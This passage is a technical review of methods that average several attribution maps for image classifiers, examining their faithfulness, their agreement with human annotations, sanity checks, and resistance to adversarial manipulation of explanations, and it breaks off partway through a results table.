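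Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the methods share. If each map equals the truth plus a common error $b$ and its own independent error of expected squared size $v$, the average of $J$ maps has an expected squared error of $\|b\|^2+v/J$. All five of Rieger and Hansen's methods depend on gradients, so a kink or a flat region in the network's score function could add to $b$.

The identity doesn't apply to AGG-Var, because AGG-Var divides the average by the methods' disagreement. In the first row, the methods disagree most about the first pixel, where their average is exactly right, so AGG-Var lowers that pixel's value. With Rieger and Hansen's constant, the map after rescaling to a total of one is $(0.58,0.21,0.21)$, and the error stays at about 0.02. Without the constant, the map would be $(0.43,0.29,0.29)$ and the error 0.064, three times that of AGG-Mean.

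### The region-removal test

Rieger and Hansen compared the aggregates with single methods using the region-removal score, with about 300 segments per image. A higher score means that the class score fell faster. Their later paper on this measure lists the same scores for the single methods, and also includes two controls that do not use the network. It describes the sample as 100 correctly classified images.

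The table averages the published scores over the five networks.

| Map | Mean region-removal score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 61.1 |
| LIME | 71.1 |
| Edge detector | 73.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.3 |
| Saliency | 76.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 78.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.9 |
| AGG-Mean | 81.0 |
| AGG-Var | 81.2 |

Both aggregates matched or beat every individual method on all five networks. The paper's text claims they scored higher than every individual method on every network, but its table shows AGG-Mean and Guided Backpropagation tied at 80.9 on ResNet50. AGG-Var scored 0.1 higher than both on that network.

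The size of the gain depends on the comparison. AGG-Mean scored 3.4 points more than the average of its members, 2.1 more than Grad-CAM, and 1.3 more than the best single method on each network. The last comparison is the strictest, but it uses knowledge that a user would not have in advance. Grad-CAM was best on three networks, Guided Backpropagation on one and SmoothGrad on one. Rieger and Hansen regard this as a reason to aggregate, since an average spares the user from having to guess which method suits the network. (They also suggest that the gain grows with the complexity of the network and the task, partly because it was smaller on handwritten digits.)

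These gains are small compared with that of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Rieger and Hansen report in the later paper that it outperforms random removal by a wide margin on every network. Based on the averages in the table, its improvement over random removal is 64 per cent of AGG-Mean's. ImageNet photographs usually show one prominent object, and removing the parts with strong edges tends to destroy it.

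Both papers give standard errors below 0.05, but it is unclear what scale these refer to. On the table's scale of 0 to 100, they would mean that scores for individual images vary by only about half a point ($0.05\times\sqrt{100}$), which is hard to believe when the scores for single networks differ by more than ten. The errors more likely refer to a scale of 0 to 1, where 0.05 is 5 points in the table, more than any aggregate's lead over the best single method. All the methods ran on the same images, so the differences between them are probably more precise than the scores. A paired test would have shown this, but Rieger and Hansen give none for the aggregates. The consistency across five networks is evidence for the aggregates, though the five results may share the same images.

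### From squared error to removal scores

The removal score depends only on the order of the segments, and averaging can worsen that order even while it lowers the squared error. Rieger and Hansen nevertheless treat the experiment as confirming the proof.

Averaging attribution maps can reduce their squared error but make them worse at ranking regions for removal. Suppose an image has regions A, B and C, and a network's score is 1 if both A and C are present and 0 otherwise. Let the true map be $(0.5,0,0.5)$. One method gives $(0.6,0.4,0)$ and another gives $(0,0.4,0.6)$. Each has a squared error of 0.42, and their average, $(0.3,0.4,0.3)$, has an error of 0.24. If regions are removed from the highest attribution to the lowest, both methods rank a necessary region first, so the score falls to 0 after one removal. The average ranks the irrelevant region B first, so the score doesn't fall until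 the second removal. Over three removals, the mean fall in the class score is 1 for each method and 0.67 for the average, where a larger fall is better.

The ImageNet results suggest that real methods usually don't combine so badly. But the improvement is an empirical finding, and it might not hold for other methods or images.

Rieger and Hansen also tested the link directly by averaging every pair of methods on ResNet101 and comparing each aggregate's removal score with the mean score of its two members. They reported that the aggregate's score was always lower, "confirming our theoretical results". But a higher removal score is better, so this would mean that averaging made the maps worse. They probably plotted the area under the removal curve, for which lower is better, and labelled it as the removal score. If so, every aggregate beat the mean score of its two members, but not necessarily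 the score of the better one.

### What the removed regions turn into

The ranking of attribution methods can also depend on what replaces a removed region. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images, removing the most important pixels first. They tried several kinds of replacement, including noise, constant values, shuffled pixels and images with only part of their frequency spectrum. The ranking changed greatly with the replacement, both on the ResNet50 and on a vision transformer.

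They proved that this happens even for a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_ix_i$, so Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input perform best. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, so Saliency and SmoothGrad perform best. The two results don't conflict, because the test measures a different quantity in each case.

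In a much smaller experiment, Bhatt and colleagues predicted sepsis from 17 features of intensive-care patients and measured Faithfulness Correlation for six methods. In one setting, when they replaced features with zero, the plain gradient ranked last, with 0.28. When they used the average value instead, it ranked first, with 0.63.

On ImageNet, Rieger and Hansen tested the aggregates with only one replacement, the dataset's average colour. The work of Picard and colleagues suggests that another colour might have favoured a single method enough to put it ahead of the aggregates. It also suggests that an aggregate containing both Integrated Gradients and Saliency may do fairly well on both kinds of replacement, because it includes a method suited to each. A test with one colour cannot show which effect is larger. Changing the replacement also brings problems, since Picard and colleagues found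 that the usual ones either leave much of the information in place or produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* points out that the region-removal score depends mostly on the first few segments removed, because the order of the rest hardly matters once the class score has dropped sharply. An aggregate can therefore score well even when much of its map is wrong.

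Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, distinguish between the quality of a method over many images and the quality of a single map. They applied removal measures to a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether the measures ranked four attribution methods and an edge detector consistently from image to image. The measures could be statistically unreliable, and different measures did not seem to capture the same property. A radiologist therefore can't conclude from a lead of one or two points over a hundred images that the aggregate is the better map for a particular X-ray.

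### Agreement with human annotations

Rieger and Hansen also compared the maps with human judgements. The annotations came from *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (Mohseni and Ragan, 2018), which contains 100 ImageNet pictures in 20 categories. Ten people, none of them experts on the subjects shown, used a stylus to mark the regions most relevant to each picture's category. Ten pictures fell outside the categories the networks were trained to recognise, which left 90.

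The table gives the cosine similarity between each map and the annotations, for the three networks that accept pictures of this size.

| Map | ResNet101 | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AGG-Var | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
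| AGG-Mean | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad + Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

In Rieger and Hansen's table, AGG-Var beats every single method on all three networks, and AGG-Mean beats them all on two and ties with SmoothGrad on ResNet101. They understate this in the text, where they write that the aggregates match the best single methods but don't surpass them.

The average of only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM scored 0.69, 0.70 and 0.65. It had the highest score on both ResNets, but AGG-Var scored higher on VGG19. The three weaker methods seem to have lowered the five-method average's score on the ResNets, as one would expect from the condition for beating the best member. However, Rieger and Hansen chose this pair because the two methods had the highest scores on these same 90 pictures, so its advantage might be smaller on new pictures.

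They suggest that the pair does better because averaging reduces epistemic uncertainty, meaning the uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between methods. Geometry alone is enough to produce the gain. If two maps have the same norm and a cosine of $r$ with each other, the cosine of their average with the annotation is

$$\text{(mean cosine of the two maps)}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}} .$$

The factor is above 1 whenever the maps differ. On ResNet101, the members score 0.63 and 0.60, and a similarity of about 0.6 between them would be enough to give their average a score of 0.69. The score would rise in the same way even if the network had ignored the annotated regions and recognised the pictures by their backgrounds.

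Cosine similarity also favours broad maps. If annotators mark a quarter of a picture evenly, a constant map, which doesn't depend on the picture at all, gets a cosine of $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$. That is higher than either Saliency or Integrated Gradients scored on any network, though the real annotations vary in strength and may cover a different share of the picture. Averaging a sharp map with a coarse one like Grad-CAM's fills in the gaps between isolated pixels, which may make the map easier to read but isn't evidence that it is more faithful.

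### A member that barely depends on the network

Guided Backpropagation is a questionable method to include in the average, because its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. They also trained networks on randomly permuted labels, and these networks learned nothing that generalised. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation maps from such a network still highlighted most of the digit, so a user could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

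Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and many filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image itself, regardless of the class being explained. The ordinary gradient gives random noise in the same network. Guided Backpropagation differs because it discards negative values during the backward pass. The remaining values no longer cancel, and the small local filters together reconstruct each patch of the image. Extra layers hardly change this result. Trained weights filter out some of the background, but in a trained VGG-16 the maps still looked almost the same for different classes.

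An aggregate has the same problem. Under AGG-Mean, each of the five methods supplies exactly a fifth of the total attribution, so replacing the network with a random one would hardly change the fifth from Guided Backpropagation. Integrated Gradients might add to the problem. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps keep a visible outline of the object after randomisation, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. Randomisation mainly destroys the pattern of positive and negative signs, and AGG-Mean discards the negative scores.

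Even so, leaving Guided Backpropagation out of the average might lower the removal score. It was the best single method on ResNet50 and beat the edge detector on all five networks, by 4.4 points on average. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found a similar contrast in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided Backpropagation did badly when they randomised the network, but it clearly outperformed Saliency and Integrated Gradients when they covered image patches with blurred copies.

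Binder and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the randomisation check. A method does well on the check when its maps before and after randomisation have low structural similarity. Pure noise has very low similarity to anything, so a noisy method can pass more easily than a clean one. The check also randomises layers from the output down, which leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change above them can make the grass matter, so a faithful map should still assign it no importance. They conclude that nobody should select or reject a method by this check alone.

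Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the pictures that Adebayo and colleagues used. When a picture contains one central object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the object from one group of classes. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation and the ordinary gradient highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. These example maps from simple tasks show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights, but not how strongly it does so on ImageNet.

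These results are compatible. Guided Backpropagation seems to find visually prominent parts of an image that the network also uses, which would explain its good removal score on photographs of single objects. It is much less useful for showing how two networks differ, or why a network chose one class over another. A user who wants to debug a network has good reason to leave it out of the average, even if the removal score drops by a point or two. Rieger and Hansen's removal results don't include an average without it, so the size of any drop is unknown. Sarpong and Commey still treat randomisation checks as necessary for an attribution method, though not sufficient. These checks would also be easy to run on an aggregate.

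### Averaging for steadier and simpler maps

In their 2020 work on aggregation, Bhatt and colleagues instead sought maps with low sensitivity to input changes and low complexity, meaning that a few features receive most of the attribution. They call faithfulness "hard to codify and even harder to aggregate", and they measured it only for single methods.

They proved a bound much like Rieger and Hansen's, using plain distance instead of squared distance. The error of the mean map is at most the average error of its members. They conclude from this that aggregating does better than using one method alone, but the bound doesn't establish that, for the reason already given.

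Bhatt and colleagues' result on sensitivity has the same form. For a weighted average of two methods, Average-Sensitivity is at most the weighted average of the two sensitivities. An equal mixture can still be less stable than the steadier of the two methods. Mixing a constant map equally with the gradient map of the four-pixel example halves the gradient's jump from 2.83 to 1.41, but the constant map alone doesn't jump at all. Bhatt and colleagues also found that their bound is smallest when one method gets all the weight, so minimising it means selecting the steadier method rather than combining the two.

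Averaging tends to make maps more complex. Bhatt and colleagues define complexity as the entropy of the features' shares of the total attribution, which is 0 when a single feature has all of it. The maps $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have a complexity of 0, while their mean, $(-0.5,0.5)$, has the maximum for two features, $\ln 2$. AGG-Mean averages maps that have no negative scores and each sum to one. For such maps, the entropy of the average is never below the average entropy of the members.

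To get simpler maps, Bhatt and colleagues searched for a low-entropy map between the members instead of taking the mean. One procedure moves from each member towards the mean, and from the mean towards each member, changing one feature at a time and only if the complexity falls. Another repeatedly picks the simplest point on the line between two maps. On one handwritten digit, the simplest single method had a complexity of 3.69, while the first procedure reached 3.58 and the second 3.21. If the maps were non-negative, the second procedure could only return one of the members, because entropy along a line between two such maps is lowest at an end. The improvement must therefore come from positive and negative scores cancelling out.

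To lower sensitivity, they averaged over inputs instead of methods. To explain a prediction for one patient, their procedure finds the most similar patients in the data, computes Shapley values for each, and averages them with more weight on the closest. On the intensive-care data, Average-Sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.31, while complexity rose from 2.33 to 2.61. On two other tabular datasets, sensitivity fell and complexity fell slightly. But the average describes the model's behaviour on a group of similar patients, so it will tend to hide any difference in how the model treats one patient and the neighbours.

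## Averaged maps under deliberately altered images

A change to an image that is too small for anyone to see can leave the classifier's prediction the same but greatly alter the attribution map. Sarpong and Commey summarise ways to make such changes for Saliency, Grad-CAM, and the gradient multiplied by the input. An altered X-ray could make a network that relies on a watermark appear to rely on the lungs. Rieger and Hansen tested whether an average of several methods is harder to manipulate than a single method.

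### What the adversary knows and controls

Rieger and Hansen assume that the adversary knows the network's architecture and weights and fully controls the image, but can't change the network. In the scenario that is easier to defend against, the adversary doesn't know which attribution method the user will apply and targets a different one. In the harder scenario, the adversary knows which methods are averaged, and in what proportions, and targets the average itself. They tested only AGG-Mean. AGG-Var divides by the methods' disagreement, which makes it hard to target and therefore hard to evaluate.

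Assuming that the network is fixed excludes some of the most worrying cases. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, give the example of a company that wants to hide discriminatory hiring. Such a company would usually control the network too, and Rieger and Hansen note that manipulating the weights affected every attribution method considered in earlier work. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's review of attacks and defences, describes a still stronger adversary who controls the whole system and can show users the explanation of a different, unbiased model. Averaging could help mainly when attackers supply images to a network they don't control.

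### The test on 100 images

The test used a pretrained VGG16 and an average of LRP, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency. Integrated Gradients served only as a comparison, because it took about thirty times as much computation as the other methods. The adversary tried to alter an image so that its map resembled the map of a target image.

Any two maps from the same method may already be somewhat alike, so Rieger and Hansen measured the added similarity. If $E$ is the original map, $E'$ the map of the altered image, $T$ the target map and $s$ a measure of similarity, the score is

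$$s(T,E')-s(T,E).$$

A score of zero means the adversary gained nothing. In the first three numeric columns of the table, lower values mean more resistance. The last column gives the mean squared distance between the altered and original images.

| Map | Added correlation | Added overlap of top 10% | Reduction in squared error (×10⁻⁹) | Distance between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.0027 |
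| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 3.25 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.45 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 1.76 | 0.0102 |
| AGG-Mean of three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.0013 |

The average did better than each individual method on correlation and overlap, by margins far larger than the standard errors of about 0.01. But the altered images still raised its correlation with the target map by 0.54, which is a large change. A correlation that started at 0.1, for example, would end at 0.64.

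Measured by squared error, the average barely differed from Saliency. Rieger and Hansen found informally that squared error matches visible changes poorly, probably because of outliers. It may also overstate the average's robustness, since averaged maps tend to vary less from image to image, which leaves the adversary a smaller distance between maps to reduce.

The correlation scores have a similar problem, because subtracting the starting similarity doesn't account for how much it could still rise. A gain of 0.80 from a start of 0.1 closes 89 per cent of the gap to a perfect match, and a gain of 0.54 from a start of 0.4 closes 90 per cent. Rieger and Hansen's tables give only the gains, so it is unclear whether the average started higher.

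### Was the average tested as hard?

The altered images for the average were also the closest to the originals. Rieger and Hansen see this as further support for their hypothesis that aggregation removes vulnerabilities, but it could equally mean that the test of the average was weaker. They took the search settings for the single methods from earlier work but chose their own for the average. None of the altered images looked different from the originals, so the adversary could probably have changed the images for the average more.

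A rough calculation suggests this matters. The square root of the distance gives a typical change per pixel. Dividing the added correlation by that change gives 15.0 for the average, 14.2 for Saliency, 11.8 for LRP, 8.1 for Integrated Gradients and 7.3 for Guided Backpropagation. By this measure, the average was the easiest to move. The ratio tends to be lower for methods with larger changes, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and further changes bring smaller gains. But the average's advantage over Saliency could come entirely from the smaller changes to the images.

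A fairer test alters the images by the same amount for every method. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* at four levels of change, using 1,000 ImageNet images and 500 from each of two smaller datasets. SmoothGrad and a variant with uniform noise were more robust than Saliency and Integrated Gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet.

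Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, used a set-up closer to Rieger and Hansen's, with 100 pairs of ImageNet images and VGG16. They stopped each search at the same distance from the original image. Their own method, which traces how much each position in a layer contributes to the next, preserved the original map best among the pixel-level methods they compared. Neither team tested an average of different methods.

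### Blanking out the centre

In a second test, the adversary tried to remove all attribution from a square in the middle of the map. The table shows how much of the square's original attribution remained, according to Rieger and Hansen's first paper and their 2020 follow-up.

| Map | First paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20% | 6% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2% | 2% |
| LRP | 2% | 1% |
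| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 4% |
| AGG-Mean of three | 31% | 14% |

Both papers describe the square as a quarter of the image in size, but before the alteration it held 9 to 11 per cent of the attribution in the first paper and 34 to 41 per cent in the follow-up. "A quarter" may refer to side length in the first paper, which would make the square 6 per cent of the image's area, and to area in the follow-up. The square's percentage of the attribution would then be about one and a half times its percentage of the area in both papers. The follow-up otherwise repeats the figures from the 100-image test, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

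This test gives somewhat better evidence for averaging. When the adversary targeted each of the three members separately, they kept an average of 8 per cent of their attribution in the first paper and 3 per cent in the follow-up. The averaged map kept more than the best member did, which suggests that a single alteration can't easily blank out all three maps. Still, the averaged map lost 69 per cent of its attribution in one version and 86 per cent in the other, and neither paper reports how far the altered images were from the originals.

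### Do changes aimed at one method affect the others?

Rieger and Hansen propose two reasons why averaging should help. One is that image changes designed to manipulate one method's map transfer poorly to other methods. When the adversary targeted Guided Backpropagation and the user applied LRP, the LRP map moved much less towards the target map for most of the 100 images. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) had already reported low transfer between attribution methods, and speculated that each method describes only one aspect of a network's behaviour.

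Low transfer clearly helps against an adversary who aims at the wrong method. It can also help when the adversary aims at the whole average, because one small alteration then has to serve several purposes. Suppose that an alteration of a given size can move each of $J$ maps towards its target by at most $m$, and that the best alterations for any two methods have a cosine of $\rho$. If the maps respond linearly, the average can move by at most

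$$m\sqrt{\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}} .$$

For three methods, this is $0.58m$ if the best alterations are unrelated ($\rho=0$), $0.82m$ if $\rho=0.5$, and $m$ if they are identical. Adding methods therefore helps little if they all respond to the same changes.

Attacks can transfer between related methods. Wang and colleagues attacked only Saliency on 200 ImageNet images and found that Integrated Gradients also changed, more than the smoothed methods did. Noppel and Wressnegger also note some transfer within families of methods. The three methods in Rieger and Hansen's average all depend on gradients or a closely related quantity, so $\rho$ is probably above zero. An average that included occlusion or RISE might be harder to manipulate, but Rieger and Hansen didn't test one.

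They also left out Grad-CAM, saying they considered only methods that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable. However, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list several successful manipulations of Grad-CAM, and Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, still name it as an example of a method whose reliability is in question.

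### Does averaging methods smooth the map?

The other proposed reason is that averaging smooths the map, as SmoothGrad does. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) found SmoothGrad considerably more robust to manipulation than the plain gradient. Replacing the network's ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the map worked about as well and took less computation. Rieger and Hansen object that the map then explains a different network from the one that classifies the image. They conjecture that averaging diverse methods smooths the map similarly, without changing the network and with less computation than SmoothGrad, but they didn't measure smoothness.

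Wang and colleagues proved that if the class score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, a SmoothGrad map with noise of width $\sigma$ changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of change in the image. Averaging several methods at a single image does not by itself imply such a limit.

In the four-pixel example, the gradient map jumps by 2.83 at the crease in the score function, and the gradient multiplied by the input jumps by 1.40. The average of the two maps jumps by 2.11, the mean of the two jumps, so averaging the two methods has smoothed nothing. SmoothGrad with noise of width 0.1 reduces the jump to about 0.24, because it averages over images on both sides of the crease. Averaging over methods would reduce the jump below the mean of the individual jumps only if the maps jumped in different directions.

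Too much smoothing can also make maps less faithful, even as it makes them steadier. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an early version of the paper by Yeh and colleagues, stronger smoothing on handwritten digits kept lowering sensitivity, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

### Later work on averaging as a defence

Baniecki and Biecek list Rieger and Hansen's average among the known defences. They say it works because the adversary targets only one method, but in Rieger and Hansen's main test the adversary targeted the average itself. Noppel and Wressnegger give the same explanation in a short passage on ensembles. Neither review includes a new experiment, and there seems to be no later test of averaging across methods against an adversary.

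Later experiments have mostly smoothed the maps of a single method. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested the smoothing procedure MeTFA against an adversary who adapts to it, similar to Rieger and Hansen's harder scenario. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) applied uniform smoothing to Saliency and Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. The smoothed maps resisted manipulation better than the unsmoothed ones on an ordinary network, but only about as well on networks already trained to resist it. If averaging across methods works by smoothing, its benefit might also disappear on such networks.

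### Why ordinary noise needs a separate test

Random noise almost never points in the direction that changes a map most. In an image with $d$ values, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. VGG16 takes images with 150,528 values, so if the map responds linearly, noise moves the image only about 0.3 per cent as far in the worst direction as a deliberate change of the same size. Wang and colleagues make a related objection to estimating Max-Sensitivity by random sampling.

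The two kinds of test can rank methods in opposite orders. On VGG16, Kim and colleagues measured an instability under random noise of 0.100 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.181 for Saliency, so Guided Backpropagation was more robust. In Rieger and Hansen's first blanking test, on the same architecture, Guided Backpropagation kept 2 per cent of its attribution and Saliency kept 20 per cent, so Saliency ranked higher. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that training networks on adversarial images typically made their maps more stable when the input changed, but could make them less stable under changes that preserved the prediction.

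Resistance to manipulation isn't always desirable. Noppel and Wressnegger describe adversaries who change the prediction but want the map to stay the same, so that nobody notices. A map that hardly reacts to altered images helps them. Even an edge detector would do very well in both of Rieger and Hansen's tests, because an invisible change barely moves the edges in a picture. Rieger and Hansen measured faithfulness only for the five-method averages, not for the three-method average they tested against manipulation.

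## Weights chosen to improve robustness or faithfulness

AGG-Mean gives every method the same weight on every image, even a method that does badly on the network. Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each prediction. They test the methods on altered copies of the image and compute the mixture that is most robust, most faithful, or best on the two measures combined. On ImageNet, these mixtures beat the best single method on the measure they optimise, whereas plain averages usually do worse than that method. The mixtures keep much of this lead on other measures, but the weights chosen for faithfulness fail one important test.

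### From a quality measure to weights

Start with $k$ maps $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^k$ of one image, using absolute values and dividing each map by its maximum, so that all scores lie between 0 and 1. The aggregate is

$$\phi^\omega=\sum_{i=1}^k\omega_i\phi^i,\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\omega_i=1 .$$

The procedure works for any quality measure that is an expected squared error,

$$Q(\phi)=\mathbb E\,\|\gamma_1\phi-\gamma_2\|^2 ,$$

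where $\gamma_1$ extracts some quantity from the map and $\gamma_2$ is the value it should have. For Infidelity, $\gamma_1$ adds up the attribution in a random part of the image, and $\gamma_2$ is the fall in the class score when that part changes. Decker and colleagues used parts that cover 20 per cent of the image and replaced them with a blurred copy.

In any one test, member $i$ makes the error $e_i=\gamma_1\phi^i-\gamma_2$. Because the weights add up to one, the error of the aggregate is the weighted sum of these errors, and so

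$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\mathbb E\,\Big\|\sum_i\omega_ie_i\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\omega_i\omega_jM_{ij},\qquad M_{ij}=\mathbb E[e_i\cdot e_j].$$

The self-term $M_{ii}$ is member $i$'s own score. The cross-term $M_{ij}$ is positive if members $i$ and $j$ tend to err in the same direction and negative if their errors tend to cancel. Finding the weights that minimise this sum is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that software can solve quickly without getting stuck in a local minimum. Decker and colleagues estimate $M$ from 50 random alterations of the image.

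Average-Sensitivity fits this form less directly. The main text of the paper takes $\gamma_2$ to be the map of the noisy image, $\phi(x+\varepsilon)$. For an aggregate, that map also depends on the weights, so the target moves as the weights change. The formula in the appendix solves this by using the same weights on both images:

$$\phi^\omega(x)-\phi^\omega(x+\varepsilon)=\sum_i\omega_i\big(\phi^i(x)-\phi^i(x+\varepsilon)\big).$$

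The error $e_i$ is now the change in member $i$'s own map, and everything else stays the same. The distance has to be squared, which the original definition of Average-Sensitivity does not require.

### A two-method example

Suppose two methods have sensitivity self-terms of 1.0 and 0.5 and a cross-term of 0.2. If the first method has weight $w$, the loss is

$$L(w)=1.0\,w^2+2(0.2)\,w(1-w)+0.5\,(1-w)^2 .$$

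The minimum is at

$$w=\frac{M_{22}-M_{12}}{M_{11}+M_{22}-2M_{12}}=\frac{0.3}{1.1}\approx0.27 ,$$

where the loss is 0.418. Equal weights give 0.475, and the better method alone gives 0.5. The worse method deserves more than a quarter of the weight because its changes are only weakly related to those of the better one.

If the cross-term rises to 0.5, the numerator is zero and all the weight goes to the better method. Equal weights would then give a loss of 0.625. In general, the worse method gets a positive weight only if the cross-term is smaller than the better method's self-term. The bound that Bhatt and colleagues minimised has no cross-term, so minimising it puts all the weight on one method even when mixing would lower the loss.

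For faithfulness, the best weights depend on how the experimenter alters the image. In the four-pixel example, occlusion gave the map $(3,0,0,0)$ and Integrated Gradients gave $(3,1,1,0)$. The two maps never make an error on the same set of removed pixels, so their cross-term is zero. Without rescaling the maps first, the optimal mixtures are:

| Pixels removed at a time | Infidelity, occlusion | Infidelity, Integrated Gradients | Best weight on occlusion | Best mixture | Infidelity, best mixture |
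|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.00 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.33 |
| Three | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.2 | (3, 0.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.40 |

Mixing halves the Infidelity when pixels are removed two at a time. But the second mixture would mislead someone who cares about single pixels, because it gives pixels 2 and 3 half a point each although removing either one alone changes nothing.

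### What the theory guarantees

The first theorem of Decker and colleagues is a weighted version of the error identity for plain averages:

$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_i\omega_iQ(\phi^i)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i\omega_i\|\gamma_1(\phi^i-\phi^\omega)\|^2\Big].$$

The aggregate therefore scores at least as well as the weighted average of its members. As with plain averaging, this doesn't show that it beats the best member. But one member may receive all the weight, so the optimal mixture scores at least as well as the best member on the alterations used to choose the weights.

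The last term in the formula for sensitivity should subtract the spread of the maps' changes under noise. The printed version subtracts the spread of the maps themselves, which would give a mixture of two different constant maps a negative sensitivity when it should be zero. The guarantee still holds after this correction, but disagreement between two methods doesn't improve robustness if their maps change in the same way under noise.

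The second theorem concerns weights $\hat\omega$ estimated from $m$ random alterations, which may do worse on new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega})-\min_\omega Q(\phi^\omega)\le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}} .$$

The bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many alterations. The constant $C$ is too large for the bound to justify a particular $m$. For sensitivity, $C$ grows with the square root of the number of pixels. With seven methods, 50 noisy images, a map of 224 × 224 pixels and a largest squared change of 1, the bound is about 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, while the measured sensitivities are mostly below 1. The experiments are better evidence that 50 alterations are enough, because they test the chosen weights on 200 new alterations.

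### Robustness on five networks

For the robustness test, Decker and colleagues combined Saliency, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad on five networks, using 500 ImageNet images. Four of the networks are convolutional. The fifth, MLP-Mixer, cuts the image into patches as a transformer does but mixes them with fully connected layers instead of attention. They left out Guided Backpropagation for MLP-Mixer because that network has no ReLUs. The table shows Average-Sensitivity, where lower is better.

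| Network | Best single method | Equal weights | Weights for robustness | Weights for faithfulness | Weights for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.644 | 0.456 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.349 | 0.535 | 0.364 |
| ResNet18 | 0.483 | 0.529 | 0.410 | 0.471 | 0.427 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 | 0.586 | 0.505 | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 | 0.663 | 0.473 | 0.696 | 0.483 |

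Plain averaging was less robust than the best single method on every network except MobileNetV2. On all five networks, the weights chosen for robustness gave sensitivities 15 to 32 per cent below those of the best single method, and also gave the lowest Max-Sensitivity.

Guided Backpropagation was the best single method on VGG16, AlexNet and ResNet18, and may account for much of the gain there. On ResNet18, Decker and colleagues added the methods one at a time. DeepLIFT and VarGrad together reached 0.52, adding Guided Backpropagation lowered this to 0.43, and the next four methods lowered it only to 0.41. However, they tried only one order, so any method added third might have produced the largest drop. The optimised weights also did well on MLP-Mixer, where Guided Backpropagation was absent. In the randomisation tests, Guided Backpropagation's maps barely depended on the network's weights,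 so robustness gained by including it is of doubtful value.

Sensitivity was 0.65 when three gradient-based methods were combined, 0.49 for three perturbation-based methods, including LIME, and 0.46 for all six. The small improvement from combining both types may come from the greater variety or from having twice as many methods.

### Faithfulness, including two transformers

The faithfulness test used a different set of seven methods: GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM, which builds its map from the main pattern of variation in the last feature maps. The networks included small versions of the transformers DeiT and Swin. The table shows Infidelity, where lower is better.

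| Network | Best single method | Equal weights | Weights for faithfulness | Weights for robustness | Weights for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.678 | 2.514 |
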